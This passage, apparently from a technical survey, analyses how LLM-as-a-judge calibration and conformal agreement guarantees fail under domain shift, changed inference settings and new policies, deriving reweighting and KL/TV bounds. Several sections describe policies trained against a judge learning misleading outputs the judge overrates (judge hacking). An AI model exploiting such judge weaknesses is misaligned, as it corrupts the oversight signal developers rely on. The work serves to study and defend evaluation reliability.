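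A transfer counts as harmful if the adjusted probabilities were further from the truth than the original ones, measured by mean squared error. In the main group of 448 transfers, Platt scaling fitted in the source domain did harm in 34%, and temperature scaling fitted with just 16 labels from the target domain did harm in 9%. The two results differ in both the method and the origin of the labels, so the other two combinations matter as well. A second set of 448 transfers repeated the test with answers from a different model.

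| Adjustment | Origin of the labels | Harm rate, main transfers | Harm rate, second answer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Source domain | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling | Target domain | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling | Source domain | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling | Target domain | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Target labels reduced the harm in every row, but a large part of the gap between 34% and 9% comes from the choice of method. With source labels alone, switching from Platt to temperature scaling lowers the harm rate to 13%. This is probably because Platt scaling's added constant pulls the probabilities towards the share of correct answers in the source domain, which may be quite different in the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the multiplier was almost zero, so the judge gave nearly every answer the same probability.

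These numbers are uncertain because each domain had only 40 questions. The 95% intervals are 0.18 to 0.48 for the harm rate of 0.34 and 0 to 0.24 for the rate of 0.09. Most labels came from fixed rules, such as matching a number or running unit tests, and none came from humans. For the summaries, a small language model decided 65% of the labels. The eight judges in the main group had at most 7 billion parameters.

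Calibration fitted on another domain was no safer for a stronger judge. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study, it made the probabilities worse on average. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved them and harmed none of its 56 transfers. A judge whose probabilities are already fairly good has less to gain from another domain's correction.

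Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't, in general, detect a bad transfer from the difference in accuracy between the source and target domains. Suppose a judge states a probability of 1/4 for half of the answers and 3/4 for the other half, and is perfectly calibrated in the source domain. In one target domain, nothing changes. In another, the answers given 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time, and those given 3/4 are correct one quarter of the time. In each of the three domains, half of the answers are correct, so the accuracy gap is zero in both transfers, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25 in the main transfers and 0.09 with the second answer model, and neither was clearly different from zero.

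Collecting more unlabelled answers from the new domain does not solve the problem either, unless we assume something about how the labels relate to the answers. Suppose all the answers in the new domain look alike, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are correct. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any procedure that relies on them will give the same probability in both, and that probability will be off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

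Sixteen labels can improve a judge's probabilities, but they can't restore an agreement guarantee. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the cases, so any threshold on the new scale accepts the same cases as some threshold on the old one. The guarantee depends on how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts in the new domain. Sixteen labels are too few to certify that rate at α = 0.10, which takes at least 22 accepted cases. Keeping the old threshold after adjusting the probabilities can also make decisions worse. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers at a fixed confidence of 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the acceptance rate from 74% to 37% and increased the loss, counting each abstention as half an error.

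The right calibration can vary widely even within one set of texts. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used conformal prediction to put an interval around a judge's rating that should contain the average human rating 90% of the time. The judge rated 1,600 summaries that three people had also rated on a scale from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and one of the best of the nine methods, the average interval was 0.69 points wide for consistency with the source and 2.62 points wide for coherence. Coverage was close to 90% for both because Sheng and colleagues calibrated each criterion on its own human ratings. Intervals as narrow as those for consistency would be far too narrow for coherence, even though the summaries and the judge are the same.

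### Running the same judge with different settings

The meaning of a confidence score can change even if the prompts, the policy and the annotators all stay the same. A developer may store the judge's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization, or change the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output probabilities sharper or flatter. Neither change affects the texts or the human labels, so the distribution of labels given the full text stays the same. But the judge may now give the same texts different scores, which can cause a large conditional shift in the distribution of labels given the score.

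If a judge chooses between two verdicts and uses the probability of the chosen one as its confidence, halving the temperature squares the odds of that verdict. A confidence of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1. If the developer calibrated a threshold of 0.90 at the old temperature and keeps it at the new one, the judge will accept every verdict that used to have a confidence of 0.75 or more. The verdicts don't change, but many that the judge used to withhold now count as certified.

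Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect on eight small language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions and did no judging. For each question, the output was a set of options meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated cutoffs under each of 12 configurations, which combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. They then tested each configuration's cutoffs on the models running at the lowest precision and temperature.

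On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained the correct option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. The method keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. At a high temperature, the probabilities are more even, so a correct option that the model ranks low still gets a moderate probability. At a low temperature, that probability can shrink to almost zero, and the option then falls below a cutoff set at the high temperature.

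The effect on coverage varied a lot between tasks. On a set of common-sense questions, coverage fell from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%, while on a dataset of commands for mobile phones, it stayed within a few points of the target on average. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts how bad a mismatch is, so a developer who changes the settings has to measure the effect.

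If the settings are likely to vary, one suggestion is to calibrate under each configuration and use the most cautious threshold. This works for prediction sets, because enlarging a set never removes a correct option. It is less safe for a judge that abstains, because its disagreement rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. A developer who controls the judge can avoid the problem by running it with the settings used for calibration. If the settings change, the developer can rescore the labelled examples and compute a new threshold without new human labels.

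## Reweighting the calibration data, and why it stops at the edge of that data

When a new policy causes a covariate shift, the old labels are still right, but the labelled answers come in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects the proportions. If the new policy writes padded answers five times as often as the old one did, each labelled padded answer counts five times. Reweighting is attractive because it needs no new human labels.

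### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to reweight the calibration data without losing the guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each calibration case a score for how badly the true label fits the model's prediction. It adds one infinitely bad score to stand in for the new case, whose label is unknown, and takes a high quantile of all the scores as a cutoff. It then keeps every label for the new case that would score no worse than the cutoff.

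The weighted version needs the likelihood ratio of each input x,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Calibration case i then gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new case, and the infinite score gets the share w(x) divided by the same total. The cutoff is the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and α is 0.20, so the cutoff is the lowest score at which the combined share reaches 0.80. With equal weights, each score has a share of one tenth, as does the infinite one, and the cutoff is 0.8. If the new policy makes the three highest-scoring cases twice as likely and the other six half as likely, and the new case has a ratio of 1, the scores up to 0.8 have a combined share of only 0.7 and the cutoff rises to 0.9. If the new case has a ratio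 of 3, all nine scores have a combined share of only 9/12, or 0.75. No finite cutoff reaches 0.80, so the prediction set has to include every label.

In effect, the method abstains on cases that were too rare in the old distribution. With 500 labels, an average weight of 1 and α = 0.10, this happens once the new case's ratio exceeds about 56.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the change is a covariate shift and the new distribution gives zero probability to anything that had zero probability under the old one. The proof adapts the earlier argument from exchangeability. The probability that the test case is case i is now proportional to w(xᵢ) instead of being the same for all n + 1 cases, and the shares above are these probabilities. The ratio w only has to be right up to a constant factor, because that factor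 cancels out.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers, and created a shift by resampling the test data. At a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. When they estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, coverage was 91.0%. Coverage varied more from one trial to the next than it does without a shift, because unequal weights lower the effective sample size. A common approximation for it is

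(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Ordinary conformal prediction showed almost the same spread when tested without a shift and with that many randomly chosen labels. Even with five input variables, one of the two classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case was new, which makes the ratio infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to prevent this.

### Weights in a threshold test

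The theorem guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. A developer who wants the agreement guarantee has to use the weights in the binomial test instead. If no weight exceeds B, the simplest way is to keep each labelled case with probability w(x)/B and discard the rest. If the original cases were independent draws from the old policy's distribution, the kept cases are independent draws from the new policy's distribution, and the threshold scan works on them as before.

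In the running example, the likelihood ratio is 5 for padded answers and 0.56 for ordinary ones, so B is 5. The developer keeps all 20 accepted padded cases, including the 8 disagreements, and about 20 of the 180 ordinary ones. The disagreement rate among these 40 cases is about 21%, so the threshold correctly fails. Thinning the data this way reveals the problem but can't make the judge better on padded answers.

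Thinning also wastes labels, since on average it keeps only one case in B. To end up with the 200 accepted cases of the original test, the developer would have needed 1,000. Keeping every case and weighting it is more economical, with an effective sample size of 72 instead of 40. But a weighted count of disagreements is not a binomial variable. The developer has to show that the average of

w(x) · (D − α)

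over accepted cases is reliably below zero, where D is 1 if people disagree with the verdict and 0 if they agree. A single disagreement can add up to (1 − α)B to this sum, so any bound that holds for every distribution with such weights gets looser as B grows.

### The size of the weights for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small differences between two policies therefore multiply. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio averages 0.05 nats per token, so a typical token is about 5% more probable under the new policy than under the old. Over a 300-token answer, this adds up to a KL divergence of 15 nats, and a typical answer from the new policy is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable under that policy as under the old one.

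Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018) that, when the log ratio stays close to its average, reweighting needs a sample of roughly e to the power of the KL divergence. With far fewer cases, the weighted average is unreliable. Reweighting here would need about 3.3 million human labels. 500 labels are enough for a divergence of up to about 6.2 nats, or 0.02 nats per token at this length.

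Weighted conformal prediction would remain valid here but useless. A typical new answer has a ratio in the millions, far above the limit of 56, so nearly every prediction set would contain all the labels.

For language models, a developer can in principle calculate the ratio exactly instead of estimating it, by feeding each old answer to both models and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Landesberg and Narayan tried this on the answers from their base policy. The base policy's clone differs only in the random seed, so every ratio should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the answers. It was 26%, which they suspect was caused by differences in how the text was split into tokens and randomness in the provider's service. For the three policies that differed from the base by more than the seed, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7%, equivalent to 20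 to 35 answers out of almost five thousand.

### A high effective sample size with poor overlap

The usual remedy for extreme weights is to smooth them. Landesberg and Narayan replaced each weight with one that depends only on the judge's score and averages 1 over the whole sample. This raised the effective sample size for the three policies to between 82% and 95%. Averaged over all their settings, however, reweighting put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, about the same as chance, although they had expected it to rank the policies well. When each policy instead wrote fresh answers, and they scored these with the calibrated judge and adjusted for answer length, 94% of pairs were in the right order.

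The problem is visible in the effective sample size, which is n / (1 + the variance of the weights) when the weights average 1. An effective sample size of 95% of n therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.22, so most weights are fairly close to 1. Weights this even barely change the mix of answers from the old policy's, so the smoothed estimate for every policy is close to the base policy's average. This probably also explains why the smoothed estimates had small errors, about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the deliberately unhelpful policy left out. The remaining policies were similar in quality, so estimates near the base average were roughly right for all of them but were little help in telling which policy was better.

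Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of a reweighted estimate. Choose any region of possible answers. Let a be the share of the new policy's answers in that region and b the share of the old policy's answers. Then

standard error ≥ σ · a / √(b·n) · √(1 + χ²),

where n is the number of old answers, σ is the smallest noise in the labels anywhere in the region, and χ² measures how much the likelihood ratio varies inside it. If the old policy rarely wrote answers in the region, b is small and the bound is large.

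They defined the region as the answers typical of the new policy, set so that 90% of that policy's own answers qualify. Across the three policies, between 19% and 49% of the base policy's answers fell into this region. They advise against relying on old answers when this share is below 70%, and calculate that poor overlap inflated the standard errors by factors of 24 to 61.

Rare visits to the region can't explain most of that inflation. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.19, the term a/√b is only about 2.1. Of the three policies, the one with the best overlap, 49%, also had the largest inflation, and the one with 19% had the smallest. The rest of the inflation must come from χ². The old policy wrote a fair number of answers in the region, but the likelihood ratio varied enormously among them.

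The bound also applies only to the true weights. Setting every weight to 1 would give a smaller standard error, but the estimate would then be the old policy's average. Smoothing the weights brings the standard error below the bound but introduces a bias, which neither the standard error nor the effective sample size measures.

The effective sample size can be misleading even when the weights are perfect, because the formula uses only the cases in the calibration set. Suppose 30% of the new policy's answers are of a kind that the old policy wrote once in 10,000 times. A calibration set of 500 answers from the old policy has a 95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none and nothing else has changed, all 500 cases have a weight of about 0.7, so the effective sample size is the full 500 even though the estimate ignores 30% of the answers the judge will score.

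Afrin and Shihab ran into a similar problem when they moved a judge's calibration between domains. They first checked that their weighting worked, using artificial labels and a strong covariate shift designed to make the unweighted fit go wrong. In that test, estimated weights reduced the mean squared error of the judge's probabilities from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did. On the real domains, the error was 0.362 with or without weights.

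For the real domains, Afrin and Shihab computed the weights with a classifier that tried to tell source questions from target questions by their words. In the median transfer it separated them perfectly, so no source question looked like a target question. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, because they had capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest to average 1, which left the weights almost equal. An effective sample size close to the maximum can therefore mean either that nothing has changed or that the two sets have nothing in common. A developer should check how well the classifier separates the two sets before trusting the weights.

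### Two worlds with the same calibration data

The calibration support is the set of outputs that the calibration distribution can produce. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues does not cover new outputs outside this set, and any other method also needs some condition of this kind.

Let U be a set of outputs that the old policy never produces and the new one sometimes does. In world A, people agree with the judge's verdict on every output in U, and in world B they disagree with every one. People label all other outputs the same way in both worlds. The change of policy is a pure covariate shift in either world, because an output's label never depends on which policy wrote it.

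The calibration data and the new policy's unlabelled outputs each have the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only these data will choose its threshold in the same way in both. If the judge accepts outputs in U at that threshold, all of those verdicts are right in world A and wrong in world B. More calibration labels from the old policy won't help, because the old policy never produces outputs in U.

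Afrin and Shihab use the same kind of construction in their argument about unlabelled data, where any stated probability is off by at least 1/4 in one of two cases. They don't restrict how the labels may change, so their argument also covers answers that the old policy could have written. The argument with U shows that the problem remains even if people never change their minds about any answer, as long as some answers were never available to label.

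The damage is limited if few accepted outputs lie outside the support. Suppose their share is u, and reweighting has correctly established that people disagree with at most a share r of the other accepted verdicts. The worst case is that people disagree with everything outside, which gives a disagreement rate of

(1 − u) · r + u.

With u = 0.05 and r = 0.10, this is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145, so a judge certified at a 10% error rate could be wrong in 14.5% of its accepted verdicts. With u = 0.20, the figure would be 28%.

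To guarantee at most 10% disagreement in the worst case with u = 0.05, the developer would have to certify the supported part at about 5.3%. Out of 200 accepted cases, the binomial test would allow only 6 disagreements instead of 14, even if the weights were all equal. The running example has 12, so it would fail. The worst case may well be too pessimistic. If the supported part were certified at 10% and people disagreed with 40% of the verdicts outside the support, as they did for padded answers, the overall rate would be 11.5%. But the developer can't know the disagreement rate outside the support without labelling some of those outputs. The judge could also abstain on all outputs outside the support, if someone can recognize them.

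Strictly speaking, a language model rarely gives any response a probability of zero, although common sampling settings do rule out the least likely tokens. This is little comfort. If the old policy produces outputs in U with probability ε, the chance that even one of n calibration cases falls in U is at most n·ε. For 500 labels and a probability of one in a million, that is 0.05%. In the other 99.95% of cases, the calibration data look exactly as they would if U were impossible. Outputs that are merely very rare under the old policy are therefore almost as unprotected as impossible ones. (Policies whose ratio to the old one is capped by design avoid this.)

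### Weighting in a compressed space

Many of the differences between two policies don't affect whether the judge is right. If a new policy opens every answer with an unusual greeting, the likelihood ratio is enormous even if the greeting never affects a verdict. A natural solution is to summarize each output in a few features and compute the weights from those.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case in which this is valid. A person's ancestry affects their genes, which affect how long they live. If a new population has a different mix of ancestries, but the distribution of genes within each ancestry is unchanged, then the likelihood ratio of the genes is just the likelihood ratio of the ancestries, so there is no need to compare two distributions over whole genomes.

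For a judge, the compressed state z of an output must meet a similar condition. Among outputs in the same state, the judge's confidence and errors must have the same joint distribution under the new policy as under the old one. Every state the new policy reaches must also occur in the calibration data.

The earlier prose-and-lists example meets both conditions, because agreement was 96% for prose and 66% for lists under either policy. The weights are 0.5 for prose and 3 for lists. Weighting the old labels gives the correct agreement under the new policy, 78%, but the 200 labels still have an effective sample size of only 100.

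*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) bases its method, RoWCI, on this idea. RoWCI converts each input into a structured state that is meant to explain the judge's errors, then applies weighted conformal prediction to those states. The paper proves that this restores the target coverage in "Z-space", the space of these states. It also reports coverage closer to the target than rival methods when the model, response policy or topic changed. The proof can carry over to actual outputs only if the state captures everything about the judge's errors that differs between the policies. Unlabelled outputs can't confirm this, because it is an assumption about human labels.

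In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use a small language model to compress each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier estimates the likelihood ratio from these numbers. Lin and colleagues also replace the new case's weight with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration set, because the true weight would often force the prediction set to include every label.

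With this change, they lose the exact guarantee and instead prove a coverage of 1 − α minus a gap, which they bound under additional assumptions. The main assumption is smoothness, which means that if two prompts are a distance d apart in the embedding space, the total variation distance between the distributions of their conformal scores is at most L·d, for some constant L. The gap is then at most 2L times the average weighted distance between the calibration prompts and the new one. With L = 1 and an average distance of 0.05, a 90% guarantee would fall to 80%. Estimating L for the new domain would require labels from it.

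Lin and colleagues had 16 open models from the Llama-2 generation answer multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Their method gave every model higher median coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, with only modestly larger prediction sets. Coverage improved most where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest short of the target.

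The method would not correct for a new policy that answers the same prompts. The prompt distribution would be unchanged, so the true weights would all be 1 and the method would reduce to ordinary conformal prediction. A developer could also embed the responses, but the smoothness assumption would then have to hold for them too.

With Lin and colleagues' default constant, the method does not become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, although they also expect it to, since such weights would indicate a large shift. If every weight is equally low, so is the constant, and the common factor cancels. The method then gives the same answer as if nothing had changed, much as in Afrin and Shihab's perfectly separated domains. It does become more cautious when a few cases carry most of the weight. At α = 0.10, it includes every label once the effective sample size falls below 9.

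Whether optimized outputs satisfy the condition on z depends on how the optimization works. If the judge picks the best of n answers that the old policy wrote to the same prompt, an answer's chance of winning depends only on how its score ranks among the old policy's possible answers to that prompt. Two answers with the same rank therefore have the same likelihood ratio, so weighting by rank would be valid, at least with exact ranks and no ties. A state that recorded only topic and length would not be enough, because among answers with the same topic and length, selection would favor those the judge overrates as well as good ones.

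Training a policy against the judge offers no such safe choice of z, because it changes the policy's parameters and so can change the mix of answers that have the same score, length and style. Suppose a trained policy writes 60% lists, as before, but has learned to write lists that look authoritative and are wrong, so that people agree with only 40% of the judge's approvals of them. Weighting by style still predicts 78% agreement, but the actual figure is 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 62%.

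Smoothness is just as doubtful here. A short phrase that makes the judge approve a bad answer may barely move the answer's embedding, yet it completely changes the judge's error. Training that rewards high scores tends to find such phrases if they exist, so it leads to the places where L is large.

Compression can also hide missing support. The old policy wrote lists but never the misleading ones, so the overlap looks complete in the compressed space and the weights are moderate. Worlds A and B are both still possible, with the misleading lists as U. We would need human labels on the new policy's lists to tell them apart, which reweighting was supposed to avoid.

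## Bounding the loss by the distance between the old and the new policy

Reweighting is meant to correct the calibration data for a new policy. Another approach is to keep the threshold and bound how much worse the judge's error rate could get. If the new policy's outputs are distributed almost like the old one's, the error rate can't have changed much.

This is easiest to see for conformal coverage. Once the calibration set has fixed the cutoff, each new case either has its true label in the prediction set or doesn't, so coverage is the probability of an event. The total variation distance (TV) limits how far any such probability can move. Coverage therefore changes by at most TV for any given calibration set, and also on average over calibration sets. Under the new policy it is at least

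1 − α − TV.

Correia and Louizos (2025) give this argument in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Unlike reweighting, it allows any kind of shift, because the total variation distance is between the joint distributions of cases and labels. If people label each text as before, the distance depends only on the texts, and if the prompts are also unchanged, it depends only on the two policies.

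### What abstention does to the bound

The agreement guarantee concerns only the accepted cases, and the whole shift may fall on them. Let a be the acceptance rate under the old policy. Accepted errors then make up at most αa of all cases, and the new policy can add at most TV to that share. The disagreement rate rises most if the new errors replace accepted cases that were right, because the number of accepted cases then stays the same. The worst-case rate is

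(αa + TV) / a = α + TV/a.

In the running example, the judge accepts 200 of 500 cases, so a is 0.4. With α = 0.10 and TV = 0.05, the worst-case error rate among accepted cases is 0.10 + 0.05/0.4 = 0.225. Out of 1,000 cases, the judge accepts 400 and gets 40 wrong, and in the worst case the new policy replaces 50 of the 360 right ones with wrong ones. If the judge accepted only 20% of cases, the error rate could reach 35%.

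To promise at most 10% disagreement under the new policy, the developer would have to certify the judge at 0.10 − TV/a under the old one. With TV = 0.05 this is impossible, because even a judge with no disagreements under the old policy could have a 12.5% disagreement rate under the new one. With TV = 0.01, the required level is 7.5%, which allows 9 disagreements in 200 accepted cases, fewer than the 12 in the running example.

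The developer can observe the new acceptance rate without any labels, and a change in it tightens the bound. Suppose TV is known to be 0.05. If acceptance rises from 40% to 45%, accepted errors are still at most 9% of all cases, so the disagreement rate is at most 20%. If acceptance falls to 35%, the five-point drop accounts for the entire distance, so accepted errors are at most 4% of all cases and the disagreement rate is at most 4/35, or about 11%. The bound reaches its worst case of 22.5% only when the acceptance rate is unchanged, so a stable acceptance rate should not reassure the developer.

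### From KL divergence to a disagreement rate

Training software usually reports KL divergence, not TV. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats gives a TV of at most 0.071, so the worst-case disagreement rate is 0.10 + 0.071/0.4, or about 0.277. Pinsker's inequality stops being informative about TV at 2 nats, where its upper bound reaches 1. For this judge, the bound on the disagreement rate becomes uninformative much earlier, at about 0.26 nats, where the inequality allows a TV of 0.36, which is enough to make every accepted verdict wrong.

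For larger divergences there is the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality,

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)),

which always stays below 1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the point at which it becomes tighter than Pinsker's at about 1.6 nats. This doesn't help the judge, because at 10 nats the limit on TV is 0.99998. Neither inequality then says anything about the disagreement rate.

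Both conversions are wasteful when errors are rare. Raising a probability from 4% to 11% takes more than four times as much KL divergence as raising one from 46% to 53%, but TV treats the two changes alike. A sharper bound uses the binary KL divergence. If an event has probability p under the old policy and q under the new one, then

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

The inequality holds because reducing each output to a yes or a no can't increase the divergence. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows how much tighter it is than Pinsker-type bounds for small probabilities. In the running example, accepted errors can make up 4% of all cases under the old policy. At a divergence of 1 nat, that share can grow to about 52%, whereas Pinsker's inequality only limits it to 75%.

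A limit on accepted errors is not yet a limit on the disagreement rate, because the acceptance rate may change too. We can calculate the exact worst case by sorting cases into three groups: accepted and right, accepted and wrong, and undecided. If the acceptance rate goes from a to a′ and the disagreement rate from α to r, the KL divergence between the old and new shares of these groups is

kl(a′, a) + a′ · kl(r, α).

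Minimizing this over a′ gives the smallest divergence at which a disagreement rate of r is possible:

−ln(1 − a(1 − e^(−kl(r, α)))).

For a = 0.4 and α = 0.10, the results are as follows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Limit on disagreement from Pinsker's inequality | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| 0.01 | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 65.9% | 37.7% |
| 0.45 | none | 100% |

The policy in the last row is like the old one except that it never writes an answer on which the judge gives a correct verdict. Those answers made up 36% of cases, so every other answer becomes 1/0.64 times as likely, and the divergence is ln(1/0.64), or 0.446 nats. The developer would notice this change because acceptance would fall to about 6%. But a divergence of only 0.92 nats is enough to make every accepted verdict wrong while keeping acceptance at 40%.

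### How far training moves a policy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports the kind of divergence this bound uses, the KL divergence from the starting policy measured over whole answers. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a judge rated correct, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Wang had set each judge's threshold on answers from that policy.

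With the smaller model and a judge of 3 billion parameters, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 27% to about 49%, by which point the new policy was 5.0 to 7.3 nats from the old one. With the larger model and a judge of 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose by a similar amount, from 22% to about 45%, at a distance of 13.5 to 15.8 nats (measured in only two of four runs). All the bounds above are vacuous at these distances. KL divergence was also a poor measure of the damage, which was similar in the two cases even though one distance was more than twice the other.

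Other papers report far smaller KL divergences, but these may be averages per token. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and logged a KL divergence of 0.00093 after 15 steps and 0.00725 after 45. Between those steps, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If the divergences were for whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would put the two checkpoints within about 0.02 and 0.06 of the starting policy in total variation distance. No probability could then differ by more than about 0.08 between them, which is less than the observed drop of 0.17. Chance could explain part of that drop, which amounts to 14 answers, but the divergences are more likely to be per-token averages. For answers of 300 tokens, 0.00725 per token adds up to about 2.2 nats.

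If the reported divergences are again read as per-token figures, even a policy that has hardly changed can be too far from the old one for the bound to be useful. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run. It stayed near 0.0002 in four other runs, where the learning rate was too low to change the policy meaningfully. At 300 tokens per answer, 0.084 and 0.0002 would become 25 nats and 0.06 nats. The exact worst-case disagreement rate at 0.06 nats is about 30%.

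A low average distance per token can hide a few large changes. If 6 of 300 tokens contribute half a nat each and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 0.01 nats per token, but the total is 3 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Yet inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gains from training.

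Reinforcement learning may even be a favourable case. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the policies that solve a new task, it tends towards those closest in KL divergence to the original policy. Supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away with similar performance.

However, TV can be small even when the KL divergence is large. Suppose 2% of the new policy's answers contain a long passage that the old policy would almost never write, which gives those answers a log-likelihood ratio of 500 nats, and the rest are unchanged. The KL divergence is about 10 nats, but TV is only 0.02, which limits the disagreement rate to 15%.

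Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate TV without access to the two probability densities. A developer who can run both language models does have access to them. If w is the likelihood ratio of an answer, then

TV = the average of max(0, 1 − w) over the old policy's answers.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so extreme weights don't make this estimate unreliable, as they do with reweighting. With 1,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error is at most 0.016. However, both models must compute their probabilities in exactly the same way, and Landesberg and Narayan found that even a clone of a policy did not meet this requirement. Even when it is met, the estimate will usually be close to 1 for long answers if the policies differ slightly at many tokens.

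### Why the real loss is often smaller

The unusual greeting can push TV to almost 1 without changing any verdict. The guarantee depends only on the joint distribution of the judge's confidence and its correctness. Both are computed from the output, and processing outputs can't increase the distance between two distributions, so the old and new joint distributions are at most as far apart as the two policies.

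In the running example, padded answers rise from 10% to 50% of the accepted cases. If acceptance stays at 40% and the undecided cases don't change, TV over all cases is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. The observed disagreement rate was 6%, so the bound is 0.06 + 0.16/0.4, or 46%. The actual rate is 21%, because people agree with the judge on most padded answers too. If we record only whether each case is accepted and right, accepted and wrong, or undecided, TV falls to 0.06 and the bound equals the actual rate.

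But computing this smaller distance requires knowing how often people disagree with the judge under the new policy. That takes human labels, and a developer who has them can count the disagreements directly. Unlabelled outputs show only how the confidence scores have shifted. This shift gives a lower limit on the distance, but the guarantee requires an upper limit.

### Calibration data from several policies

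So far, all the labelled examples came from one old policy. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow them to come from many sources, and even to depend on one another. The developer gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Coverage then falls short of its target by at most

Σ wᵢ · TVᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where TVᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if example i and the new case traded places. For independent cases, TVᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

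Suppose a developer has 250 labels from a recent checkpoint of a model, at a distance of 0.02 from the current one, and 250 from an older checkpoint at a distance of 0.20. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 0.20. Giving the older labels a weight of 0 would reduce that limit to 0.04 but discard half the data. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a version that gave more weight to recent observations stayed close to the target.

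The theorem assumes nothing about the shift, but the developer must fix the weights before seeing the data. A weight can therefore depend on the age of a checkpoint but not on the judge's score on the example. The bound is useful only if the weighted distances are small, and the developer needs separate evidence of that. With a single old policy at a distance of 0.05, the bound allows a loss of almost 0.10. The simple argument allows about half that, because it uses the fact that all the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution.

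Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend this to other losses. If a loss lies between A and B, its average can exceed the target by at most (B − A) times the weighted distance. The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, so the bound can cover accepted errors as a share of all cases, but not the disagreement rate among accepted cases. If a developer limited that share of errors to 4%, a single old policy at a distance of 0.05 would raise the limit to about 14%. If the judge still accepted 40% of cases, roughly 34% of those verdicts could be wrong, compared with 22.5% from the direct calculation. Farinhas and colleagues say the true distances are usually unknown, and suggest the Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber inequalities as heuristics for choosing weights.

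### Thresholds for every nearby distribution

Instead of calculating the loss afterwards, a developer can choose a cautious cutoff in advance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, pick a radius and ask for 90% coverage under every distribution within that divergence of the calibration data. They prove that this takes only an ordinary conformal cutoff at a higher level. For KL divergence, the level β is the solution of

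kl(0.90, β) = radius.

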